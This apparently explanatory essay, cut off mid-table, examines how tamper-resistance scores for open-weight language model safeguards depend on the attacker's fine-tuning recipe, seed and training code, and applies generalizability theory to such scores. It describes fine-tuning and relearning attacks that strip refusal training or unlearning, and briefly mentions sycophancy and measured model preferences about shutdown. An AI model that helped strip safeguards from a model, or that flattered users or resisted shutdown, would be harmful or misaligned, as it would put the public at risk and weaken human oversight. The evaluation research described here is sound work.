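# How much tamper-resistance scores depend on the attacker's fine-tuning recipe

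## What a tamper-resistance score measures

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. A company that keeps the weights private and serves the model over the internet can filter requests, monitor use and cut off customers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these controls applies once the weights are public. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, which an attacker can change.

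The usual tool for changing a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts them badly. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

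new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The optimizer is the rule for turning gradients into updates. AdamW, a common one, scales each weight's update by the recent history of its gradients. A schedule changes the step size, or learning rate, during the run. The attacker also chooses the data, the number of steps or epochs (full passes through the data), and whether to train all the weights or use LoRA, which uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a few small added matrices. Together these settings make up the attacker's recipe. The recipe doesn't include the seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, and the same recipe can give different scores under different seeds.

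Fine-tuning works the same way on harmful examples as on any others. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe ordinary safeguards as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, and aim to build ones that last for hundreds. They assume an attacker with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps, because someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead. A claim of tamper resistance therefore refers to some range of attacks.

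### Refusal, removal and six defenses

Most safeguards train a model to refuse harmful requests. The relevant knowledge stays in the weights, and an attacker only has to break the habit of declining. The alternative is to take the knowledge away, an approach that Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, call "ignorance-based". Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns from them, or they can train a finished model to forget, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning needs a forget set, which holds the unwanted material, and a retain set of ordinary text. The training program then minimizes

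forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much preserving the rest of the model counts against forgetting. To undo this, an attacker mounts a relearning attack: fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge back.

It is hard to tell whether an unlearned model lacks a fact or just fails to produce it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised scores on "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. This difficulty is one reason evaluators run relearning attacks even when nobody expects an attacker.

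Six defenses recur in the literature on these tests:

- RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into something close to random noise.
- TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them.
- RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector.
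- NPO, also an unlearning method, treats forget-set answers as examples of what not to write and lowers their probability relative to the original model.
- FRP sets a small share of weights to zero, choosing those that matter a good deal for the forget set and little for the retain set.
- BECON reshapes the loss on harmful data around the released weights. It makes the loss nearly flat there, so that gradients are small, and very uneven in its curvature, so that gradient steps make slow progress. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, who designed it, say that it slows harmful fine-tuning and does not prevent it.

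### One evaluation from start to finish

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON in the usual sequence. They applied it to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and saved the result as the defended checkpoint. Then, acting as the attacker, they fixed a recipe and a seed and fine-tuned the defended checkpoint on harmful questions and answers to produce an attacked checkpoint. They put malicious questions to the attacked checkpoint, and a classifier judged each answer safe or unsafe. The harm score is the percentage of unsafe answers. The utility score, a proxy for how well the model does ordinary work, came from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. After five epochs of attack, the harm score was 1.00 for BECON, 13.02 for RepNoise and 42.63 for TAR.

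Each of those figures rests on a series of decisions:

| Choice | What Nguyen and colleagues decided |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B |
| Data for building the defense | 4,972 samples from BeaverTails, a public collection of question-answer pairs that people labeled for harm |
| Attack data | 4,986 other harmful samples from BeaverTails |
| Optimizer and schedule | AdamW, with a warm-up at the start |
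| Step size | Six values |
| Length of training | Six values, from 5 to 100 epochs |
| Weights trained | LoRA, plus a smaller test that trained all weights |
| Seed | One, with three at two of the settings |
| Questions and judge | 699 malicious questions and a published classifier |
| Utility | Four standard tests, on the defended checkpoint |

The rows on data and utility deserve more attention than they usually get. Nguyen and colleagues built separate datasets for the defense, the attack and the scoring because the datasets in earlier work overlapped. Overlap with the test questions makes the defense look stronger if it is in the defense's data, and the attack look stronger if it is in the attack data. To measure utility, they compare the defended checkpoint with an undefended model on four tests, which show how much usefulness an honest user loses with BECON. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a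 set of school science questions, fell from 76.30% to 71.74%. These tests do not show whether the model still works after the attack. Hossain and colleagues also measure utility at that point.

### Three scores

The harm score above is specific to one collection of questions. Three other measures appear in many papers, and for each, a lower value after the attack means more resistance.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, on the reasoning that a model without this expert knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.98%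 on 255 held-out biosecurity questions before any unlearning, only about 26 points above chance. With so few questions, a model that guessed every answer could easily score anywhere from 20% to 30%.

StrongREJECT grades free-form answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge model rates whether the answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. A model can score well above 0 before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.64 for the original Mistral-7B-Instruct, so a score after an attack is hard to interpret without the score before it.

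Extraction strength measures how much of a known text a model can complete by itself. Researchers mostly use it with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They first fine-tune a model on these invented facts and then make it forget some of them, which means they know exactly what it had learned and from where. For an answer y of |y| tokens (words or pieces of words),

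extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens that the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a 20-token answer needs a 15-token start, the extraction strength is 0.25; if 2 tokens are enough, it is 0.9.

The baseline here is also above zero. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained a reference model only on the facts to be kept, and it still scored 0.060 on the facts to be forgotten. When they fine-tuned it for ten epochs on data that included the forgotten facts, its score rose to 0.365. The reference model had never been trained on those facts, so the increase came from new learning. Some of what a relearning attack "recovers" is also new learning, so Dorna and colleagues compare how fast an unlearned model relearns the material with how fast a model that never saw it learns it.

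### What a low score can mean

A low score after an attack may mean that the model resisted the attack, that the attack was too weak to recover anything from any model, or that the model is too badly damaged to output information it still contains.

One experiment by Chen and colleagues contains all three cases. They attacked a single RMU checkpoint at five step sizes, the largest twenty times the smallest, and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Extraction strength was 0.035 before the attack. Afterwards it was 0.047 at the smallest step size, 0.611 at the middle one and 0.134 at the largest. At the smallest step size the attack failed because the weights barely moved. At the largest it damaged the model, and utility fell from 0.581 to 0.445. Only the middle result is much evidence about RMU, and it shows that RMU did not resist the attack. FRP scored 0.178 at that same middle step size.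 This is decent evidence of resistance, because the same recipe worked on RMU and left FRP's utility intact at 0.499. However, FRP had already reduced the model's utility to 0.405 before the attack, well below RMU's 0.581.

Failed attacks can also make a ranking appear to reverse. At the smallest step size, RMU scored 0.047 and NPO 0.104, which makes RMU seem the better defense. At the next step size up, RMU scored 0.461 and NPO 0.137. This shouldn't count as a disagreement between two recipes, because the smaller step size recovered almost nothing from either model. Chen and colleagues exclude a recipe unless it raises at least one model's extraction strength by 0.10 or more. An effective attack, then, is a recipe that recovers a meaningful amount from at least one defended model without ruining its utility.

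A defense can damage a model before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it highly tamper-resistant but useless. Published defenses can do milder damage. Hossain and colleagues found that a public TAR checkpoint reduced the worst StrongREJECT score after attack by 0.12, but that before any attack it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Multiple-choice accuracy can hide such damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a WMDP question on which two models, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU, pick the same wrong option. When asked to write out an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment and the RMU model wrote a sentence unrelated to the question. This is a single example, but across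 the paper's tests NPO reduced utility far more in free-form writing than in multiple choice.

Reporting the change in a score instead of its level avoids some of these problems but creates another. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model and then attacked it. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions went from 0.562 to 0.535, which looks like perfect resistance. But the noise had removed hardly any knowledge, so there was almost nothing to recover.

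A high score can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the recipe that maximized StrongREJECT alone, one model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its compliance dangerous. They therefore accept only attacks that leave the model with at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* instead stops an attack when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. Both limits are reasonable, but they will not always allow the same attacks.

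### Two recipes, opposite winners

Even after failed attacks and ruined models are excluded, which defense scores better can depend on the attacker's fine-tuning recipe. Fan and colleagues used NPO and RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked both models with two recipes. The first fine-tuned them for 100 steps on the forget set. The second fine-tuned them for 250 steps on unrelated tasks: school arithmetic, the sentiment of film reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. Both recipes restored some of the removed knowledge, but the first restored more. Measured by WMDP accuracy, NPO resisted the first recipe better than RMU did, while RMU resisted the second better.

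The two recipes used the same step size but different data, numbers of steps and batch sizes, so it is unclear which of these differences reversed the order of the defenses. Without making an error, a developer could report that NPO is the more resistant defense after running only the first recipe, or the less resistant one after running only the second. When two published scores differ, we therefore need to know how much of the difference comes from the defenses and how much from the recipes.

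## How generalizability theory divides the variance in a score

Educational testing has a similar problem. A student's essay mark depends on how well the student writes, the topic, and who marks it. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true value plus one error term, which combines the effects of a hard topic and a harsh marker. Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term and estimates the size of each. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the most extensive later treatment.

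Generalizability theory takes its arithmetic from analysis of variance, which statisticians often use to test whether a factor has any effect. Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that the theory does not use those tests. Its users instead estimate the size of each effect, and they must state which conditions their scores should hold across.

### Facets and universes

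Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) follows an imaginary investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure writing ability. People are her objects of measurement, meaning that the scores should show how people differ. Essay prompts and raters are her facets, the conditions of measurement that could have been different. Smith would accept any of a large number of prompts and raters, and all the acceptable combinations form her universe. She decides what is acceptable, and if she accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, her results may be of little use to an investigator interested in high school teachers.

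Smith first runs a G-study, in which a sample of people write on a sample of prompts and a sample of raters score every essay. She uses the scores to estimate a variance component for each source. In Brennan's invented numbers, people account for 0.25, prompts for 0.06 and raters for 0.02. The interaction between people and prompts accounts for 0.15, so people's ranking changes a good deal from one prompt to the next. The interaction between people and raters is only 0.04, so the raters mostly agree on the ranking. Smith then uses the components in a D-study, which predicts how reliable a different test would be. Extra prompts would improve reliability more than extra raters.

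In a tamper-resistance test, the defense takes the place of the person. The recipe and the seed are the facets, and the universe of recipes is all the attacks the developer wants the result to hold for.

### A model for attack scores

Suppose evaluators attack n_d defenses with the same n_r recipes and run every combination with n_s seeds. One combination of defense and recipe is a cell. The model for a single score is

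score = overall mean + defense + recipe + defense-by-recipe + seed within cell

The defense effect is the difference between a defense's average score over all recipes in the universe and the overall mean. The recipe effect is how much more or less than average a recipe recovers across the defenses. The defense-by-recipe effect, or interaction, is the part of the average score for a particular defense and recipe that the overall mean and those two effects don't account for. The seed effect is the difference between one run's score and the long-run average for that defense and recipe. It also includes any other variation between runs, such as inconsistent judging.

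The theory treats these effects as uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(score) = σ²(d) + σ²(r) + σ²(dr) + σ²(s)

The recipe and interaction terms have very different consequences. Here are invented harm scores, in percent, for two defenses and three recipes:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Defense B | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 produces a pure shift. Both defenses' scores rise by 20 points, and A still beats B by 10. Someone choosing between the defenses could use either recipe, but A stays below 30% only under recipe 1. Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 3 produces a swap. Scores also rise by 20 points on average, but A's rises by 30 and B's by 10, so B beats A. The disagreement between recipes that Fan and colleagues found for NPO and RMU was a swap.

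An average can completely hide an interaction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models answered both directly and through scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and manages its work. One scaffold, which split each question into parts, changed the rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.24 percentage points across all models, but the rate fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

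### From mean squares to variance components

It might seem enough to take the average score of each defense and compute the variance of those averages. That would overstate σ²(d), because averages over a few recipes and seeds differ even when the defenses are equally good. Analysis of variance corrects for this with four mean squares:

- MS(d) is the variance of the defense averages, multiplied by n_r × n_s.
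- MS(r) is the variance of the recipe averages, multiplied by n_d × n_s.
- MS(dr) starts from what is left of each cell's average after subtracting the overall mean, the defense effect and the recipe effect. Square these remainders, add them up, multiply by n_s and divide by (n_d − 1)(n_r − 1).
- MS(s) is the variance of the runs inside a cell, averaged over all cells.

Each mean square has a known expected value in terms of the variance components. Setting the observed values equal to the expected ones and solving gives the estimates:

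| Source | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | σ²(s) + n_s σ²(dr) + n_r n_s σ²(d) | [MS(d) − MS(dr)] / (n_r n_s) |
| Recipe | σ²(s) + n_s σ²(dr) + n_d n_s σ²(r) | [MS(r) − MS(dr)] / (n_d n_s) |
| Defense-by-recipe | σ²(s) + n_s σ²(dr) | [MS(dr) − MS(s)] / n_s |
| Seed within cell | σ²(s) | MS(s) |

Factories use the same formulas to check measuring instruments, by having several operators measure the same parts repeatedly. A part corresponds to a defense, an operator to a recipe and a repeat to a seed. For this factory use, *The VARCOMP Procedure*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, lists the formulas for the expected values, and *Type 2 & 3 Gauge r&R Study*, from the manual for the statistics program JASP, lists those for the estimates.

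In the table for recipes 1 and 2, defense A averages 30 and defense B averages 40. With one run per cell, MS(d) is 100, MS(r) is 400 and MS(dr) is 0, so the estimates of σ²(d) and σ²(r) are 50 and 200. For recipes 1 and 3, both defenses average 35, so MS(d) is 0. MS(r) is still 400, but MS(dr) is 100, so the estimate of σ²(d) is (0 − 100)/2, or −50.

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because it is calculated from the difference between two noisy quantities. In a typical example from Purdue University course notes, with 20 parts, 3 operators and 2 repeats, the interaction mean square is 0.71 and the error mean square is 0.99. The estimated interaction component is their difference divided by the number of repeats, or −0.14. According to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a slide course from the National Council on Measurement in Education,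 analysts often set negative estimates to zero, and a larger sample may remove the problem.

Setting a negative estimate to zero before solving for the other components can change their values. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes keeping negative estimates while solving for the other components and setting those estimates to zero only for reporting. In the Purdue example, this gives a component of 0.015 for operators, while setting the interaction to zero first gives 0.008. Both are tiny beside the 10.3 for parts, but the difference could matter in a small study of defenses. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sets negative estimates to zero and names each one. This is the better practice because a negative estimate means that the design could not separate a source from noise, and the source may still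 have an effect.

### Why each cell needs more than one run

A single run per cell gives no variation within the cell, so we cannot compute MS(s). The interaction value of 100 from recipes 1 and 3 could reflect a real difference in how the two defenses respond, or chance variation between seeds.

A second seed in each cell would show whether the swap is real or could be seed noise. Suppose the cell averages stay as they were. If the two runs in each cell are 2 points apart, so that A scores 19 and 21 under recipe 1, then MS(dr) is 200 and MS(s) is 2. The estimate of σ²(dr) is 99, and the swap is real. If the runs are 20 points apart, so that A scores 10 and 30 under recipe 1, then MS(dr) and MS(s) are both 200. The estimate of σ²(dr) is 0, and seed noise alone could account for the swap.

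A larger table does not separate the highest-order interaction from error if each cell still has only one score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, used 14,400 scores, one for each combination of conditions, and had to count the highest-order interaction as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, faced the same limit with leaderboards for AI agents, where the same combination of task, model and scaffold rarely occurs twice.

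Each repeat also has to be a new run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which one language model grades another's answers, and ran every judgment three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the first answer and returned it again. Those data would have shown almost no run-to-run variation in the judges.

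### G and Phi

A D-study combines the components into two coefficients. In these formulas n_r and n_s are the numbers of recipes and seeds in the test that someone plans to run, which can differ from those in the G-study:

G = σ²(d) / [σ²(d) + σ²(dr)/n_r + σ²(s)/(n_r n_s)]

Phi = σ²(d) / [σ²(d) + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(dr)/n_r + σ²(s)/(n_r n_s)]

G and Phi both run from 0 to 1. G is for ranking defenses, so it leaves out σ²(r), because a recipe that raises every score equally cannot change the order. Phi is for claims about the level of a score, which such a recipe does change, so it includes σ²(r). For recipes 1 and 2 above, a test with one recipe has a G of 1 and a Phi of 0.20. For recipes 1 and 3, with the negative estimate set to zero, both are 0. Brennan interprets G as roughly the correlation to expect between two tests of the same design that use fresh samples of conditions, in this case fresh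 recipes and seeds.

Suppose a larger G-study had found σ²(d) = 60, σ²(r) = 100, σ²(dr) = 60 and σ²(s) = 30. The predictions would be:

| Test | Runs per defense | G | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recipe, 1 seed | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 recipe, 3 seeds | 3 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 3 recipes, 1 seed each | 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 1 recipe, unlimited seeds | unlimited | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Three runs raise G much more when each uses a different recipe than when all three share one, because the number of recipes divides every error term and the number of seeds divides only one. With a single recipe, G cannot exceed σ²(d)/[σ²(d) + σ²(dr)], which is 0.50 here, however many seeds are run. Anand derives the same ceiling for benchmarks with a single judge, where questions take the place of seeds.

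If the G-study had only one run per cell, evaluators could still predict G for tests with one seed per recipe, because the formula then uses σ²(dr) and σ²(s) only as a sum. But they could not predict how much extra seeds would raise G.

Coefficients are easy to misread. They are ratios, so the same improvement costs more near the top of the scale. Brennan calculates that raising G from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more test items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. They also depend on how much the defenses differ, and a study of five or six defenses estimates that poorly. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect:

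minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

Relative error variance is everything in the denominator of G except σ²(d). In the invented example, a test with one recipe and one seed could detect a difference of about 26 points between two defenses, and a test with three recipes could detect about 15. This detectable difference doesn't depend on σ²(d). In Anand's data, its uncertainty was about 7% either way, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems was over 100%.

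A developer may also want to claim that scores are below a fixed limit λ. For such claims Brennan gives a version of Phi that takes account of the distance between the limit and the overall mean μ:

Phi(λ) = [σ²(d) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(d) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

Absolute error variance is everything in the denominator of Phi except σ²(d). If the overall mean is 35 and the limit is 15, the one-recipe, one-seed test above scores 0.71 instead of 0.24. The value is higher because the defenses are, on average, so far from the limit that errors seldom put one on the wrong side of it, even though the measurements are no more precise.

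### Crossed and nested designs

All of this assumes a crossed design, in which every defense faces every recipe. In a nested design, each defense faces its own set of recipes. Published results are often nested in effect, because different groups test their own defenses with different recipes.

Nesting makes rankings less reliable because the recipe effect no longer cancels. In the first table, A beats B under both recipe 1 and recipe 2. But if one paper attacked A with recipe 2 and another attacked B with recipe 1, the published scores would be 40 for A and 30 for B, and B would look better. Relative and absolute error are equal in a fully nested design, as NCME's course shows, so G falls to the value of Phi. With the invented components, the reliability of a ranking from one run per defense drops from 0.40 to 0.24.

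The model used here treats seeds as nested because each cell has its own. The course gives a similar example from the TOEFL, an English test, in which different raters scored each pairing of examinee and task. An evaluator who reuses the same seed numbers for every defense could instead treat seeds as crossed and estimate any effect a seed has across all defenses, such as when it produces a data order that favors the attacker.

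### Fixed and random recipes

A facet is random if the conditions tested represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the whole set of interest. Seeds are random because evaluators are not interested in any particular seed. Optimizers are harder to classify, but only a few are in common use, so an evaluator who tests all of those can reasonably treat them as fixed. Step sizes are random because the few values tested are a sample from a continuous range.

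A recipe includes all these choices. Evaluators can treat it as one facet, as the model above does, or split it into several, some fixed and some random. Splitting shows which choice matters but requires far more runs. The depression study had 31 separate effects to estimate, from four facets plus the patients.

Fixing the recipes moves the interaction out of the error and into the quantity of interest:

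G with recipes fixed = [σ²(d) + σ²(dr)/n_r] / [σ²(d) + σ²(dr)/n_r + σ²(s)/(n_r n_s)]

For three recipes with one seed each, the invented components give a G of 0.89 when the recipes are fixed and 0.67 when they are random. In Brennan's writing example, fixing the prompts raises G from 0.74 to 0.88. In both cases G rises because the same data are used to support a narrower claim. The 0.89 supports the claim that one defense outperforms another against these three recipes, but it gives no information about a fourth.

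A study with one recipe is a fixed-recipe study, whether or not that was intended. If its reliability is computed only from repeated seeds, σ²(d) and σ²(dr) cannot be separated, and both count as real differences. With the invented components, the apparent G for a single run is (60 + 60)/(60 + 60 + 30) = 0.80, but the correct value for a claim about recipes in general is 0.40. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and shows that replication does not solve it. A testing company might run many reliability studies, each with a different single essay prompt, and find high reliability every time because every study has the same flaw. Ten papers that each report tight error bars over seeds for one recipe would share that flaw.

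In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three language models rating 120 pieces of writing using four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of the same model with the same wording agreed at 0.93, but G for a single rating was 0.74 when Kishore counted models and wordings as sources of error.

The same problem applies to anything else a test holds constant. If evaluators build one checkpoint per defense from one base model, they cannot tell a good method from a lucky training run, or from a method that happens to suit that base model.

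### How the choice of universe changes the answer

No defense has a single true reliability, because every variance component depends on which recipes and defenses are in the study. Anand's panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With all nine, the ceiling on G for MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, was 0.600. Without those three, it was 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 25 to 5. Both results are correct for the universe of judges they cover, though few people would choose to include a weak judge.

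Including failed attacks can lower G even when no recipe reverses the order of the defenses. In the invented table, recipes 1 and 2 agree perfectly about that order, and G for a one-recipe test is 1. Adding a recipe so weak that both defenses score 5 lowers G to 0.50, because the 10-point gap between the defenses disappears under that recipe and the formulas count the change as interaction. This is a statistical reason to restrict the universe to effective attacks, in addition to the practical ones.

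Both coefficients also depend on which defenses are included. Adding one that fails completely increases σ²(d), and therefore both coefficients, without making the good defenses easier to tell apart. Anand saw this effect in a test where judges chose the better of two answers. When the tested system's answer came first, removing models from 2023 lowered the systems' share of the variance from 33.7% to 19.8%.

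Random sampling also describes attackers poorly, because they can try many recipes and keep the best. σ²(d) measures how much defenses differ in their average scores over the universe. A test with a high G therefore ranks defenses reliably by average resistance, but their order could be different against the strongest attack.

### Uses in AI evaluation

Several groups applied the theory to AI systems in 2026:

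| Study | Objects compared | Conditions varied | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | 5 models | 4 scaffolds, 4 safety benchmarks | 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Models, or pairs of model and scaffold | Tasks and scaffolds on 9 agent benchmarks | 0.15 to 0.84 for models, 0.94 to 0.99 for pairs |
| Anand | 42 systems | Questions from 3 public benchmarks, 9 judges, 3 repeats | 0.46 to 0.74 for 30 questions and one judge |
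| Hung | 5 models' preferences among 15 outcomes | 5 ways of asking, 5 repeats | 0.35 |

The study by Gringras is the closest in subject because it asks whether a single safety score can rank models. Gringras tested six models but excluded one from the main analysis because its results on one benchmark were missing. With only five models left, the interval for G includes values that would make the score useless and values that would make it very good. The estimate also changes a lot with small changes to the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing data, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. The interaction between models and benchmarks is the largest component, at 58.8% of the random variance. Even a much larger test, with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, would have a predicted G of only 0.51. These results don't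 show that safety scores are unreliable, but they don't support relying on a single combined score. A G-study of the six defenses described earlier would have about as many objects, so its intervals would probably be about as wide.

Hardy and colleagues had far more data, 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. In their analysis of nine benchmarks, reliability depended heavily on the object of measurement. The leaderboards were very reliable for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but much less so for ranking models regardless of scaffold, because an advantage that a model has only with one scaffold then counts as error. Adding more tasks would barely help. On a web-browsing benchmark called Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited number would raise G from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise G from about 0.44 to 0.75.

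Tests of defenses require the same choice of object, which can be a single checkpoint or the method that produced it. A company that releases one checkpoint needs to know how well that checkpoint resists tampering, and can treat chance effects of its training run as part of the result. A researcher who recommends the method to others has to treat those effects as error, and needs checkpoints from several runs to estimate them.

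Hung asked models the same questions about shutdown, memory loss and similar outcomes in five prompt formats. The particular combination of model, format and outcome accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. Raising the generalizability coefficient (G) to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Noise alone can produce interactions in small designs, so Hung also ran the analysis on artificial data in which the format had no effect. The share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of those runs, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. A study of fine-tuning attacks could use the same check.

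As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a G-study of such attacks. Chen and colleagues come closest. They report scores for the same defended models under different step sizes, optimizers, data mixtures and training lengths, but they don't divide up the variance. They also mostly change one setting at a time, so their results can show whether a defense is sensitive to step size but not whether that sensitivity depends on the optimizer. However, all the defenses in each comparison are attacked with the same recipes, which is the crossed layout the formulas require.

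## Random seed, training code and scoring

An evaluator can attack the same defended checkpoint twice with the same recipe and get different scores. Some of this variation comes from fine-tuning and some from scoring, but the model for attack scores combines it all into one component, σ²(s). A difference between defenses or recipes means little unless it is large compared with this variation. Choices such as the training code and the format of the test questions can also affect scores, but they usually stay the same throughout a study, so rerunning the attack does not reveal their effect.

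### What a seed changes

A computer makes "random" choices using a series of numbers calculated from the seed. During fine-tuning, these numbers determine the order of the training examples and therefore which ones share a batch. With LoRA, they also set the starting values of some of the added matrices.

Suppose two runs start from identical weights but draw different first batches. The batches have slightly different gradients, so after one step the weights differ too. From then on, the two runs compute their gradients at different points as well as on different examples. Along any one direction in the space of weights, plain gradient descent changes the gap between the runs roughly like this:

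next gap ≈ (1 − step size × curvature) × gap − step size × (difference between the batches' gradients)

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes in that direction. Where the loss curves gently upward, the multiplier in front of the gap is between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks. The gap grows where the loss curves downward, or where it curves upward so sharply that each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. Over 100 steps, a multiplier of 1.05 enlarges a gap about 130-fold, while 0.95 shrinks it to less than 1% of its original size. AdamW rescales every update, so it follows this pattern less exactly, but small differences can compound in the same way.

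Two runs can end with very different weights and still recover the same knowledge, so their scores can be the same. Seeds should matter most when an attack is close to the border between failing and succeeding, because a small difference can then decide the outcome.

### Five runs of the same attack

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published reruns of the attacks that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had used to test their own defenses. For RepNoise, they used the developers' checkpoint, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. The original code had no randomness, because it fed the examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word when answering. Anyone who reran it therefore got the published number again, which gave no information about how much the score could vary between runs.

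Each attack on RepNoise went through the same examples once, so the five runs differed only in the order of the examples. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs. But at the two larger of the three step sizes, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the same Llama model without RepNoise.

TAR's developers had meant to shuffle their data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the code could restore a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default one. Qi's team therefore shuffled the data beforehand and ran three of the published attacks five times each on a public TAR checkpoint. Before any attack, the checkpoint's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was about 25%, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell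 within the ranges of the reruns, but the most successful run of each attack passed 60%, not far from the original model's 71%.

The evaluator takes whichever of the options A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so scoring adds no randomness and the whole swing comes from the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the defense is breakable, since an attacker can try again. The bigger problem for someone comparing defenses is that a single run could have supported either "TAR withstood this attack" or "TAR failed."

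In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level study of TAR at MIT, Zhang (2025) also found that one attack could succeed from some initializations and fail from others. Models with TAR still resisted tampering better than models without safeguards.

### One recipe in two training programs

A written recipe still leaves some decisions to whoever writes the training code. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with their own code, built on a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. Against RepNoise, the attacks were more successful and their results varied less between seeds. They made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

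The trainer was the main change, but Qi and colleagues' appendix also describes slight differences in how the two programs computed the loss and a change in how the model chose its words. RepNoise's code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (meaningless filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long), so part of each update trained the model to predict filler. The new code computed the loss only on the answers. It also drew the model's answers at random from the likely continuations, where the old code had always taken the most likely one. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

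The comparison for TAR is cleaner because Qi and colleagues computed the loss on the full text, apart from padding, to match the original setup. The attacks again tended to be steadier and more successful with the standard trainer.

Two papers could list the same optimizer, step size, data and number of steps and still report different results because of details in their training programs. Nearly every study uses a single training program, another case of Brennan's "problem of one", so error bars over seeds do not include the program's effect.

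### RepNoise and BECON with three seeds

The newest evidence comes from the BECON paper of November 2026. In single-seed tests, Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that RepNoise beat their own method in two of the attack settings, and they reran both defenses there with three seeds. These are the harm scores, in percent:

| Attack setting | Defense | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
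|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
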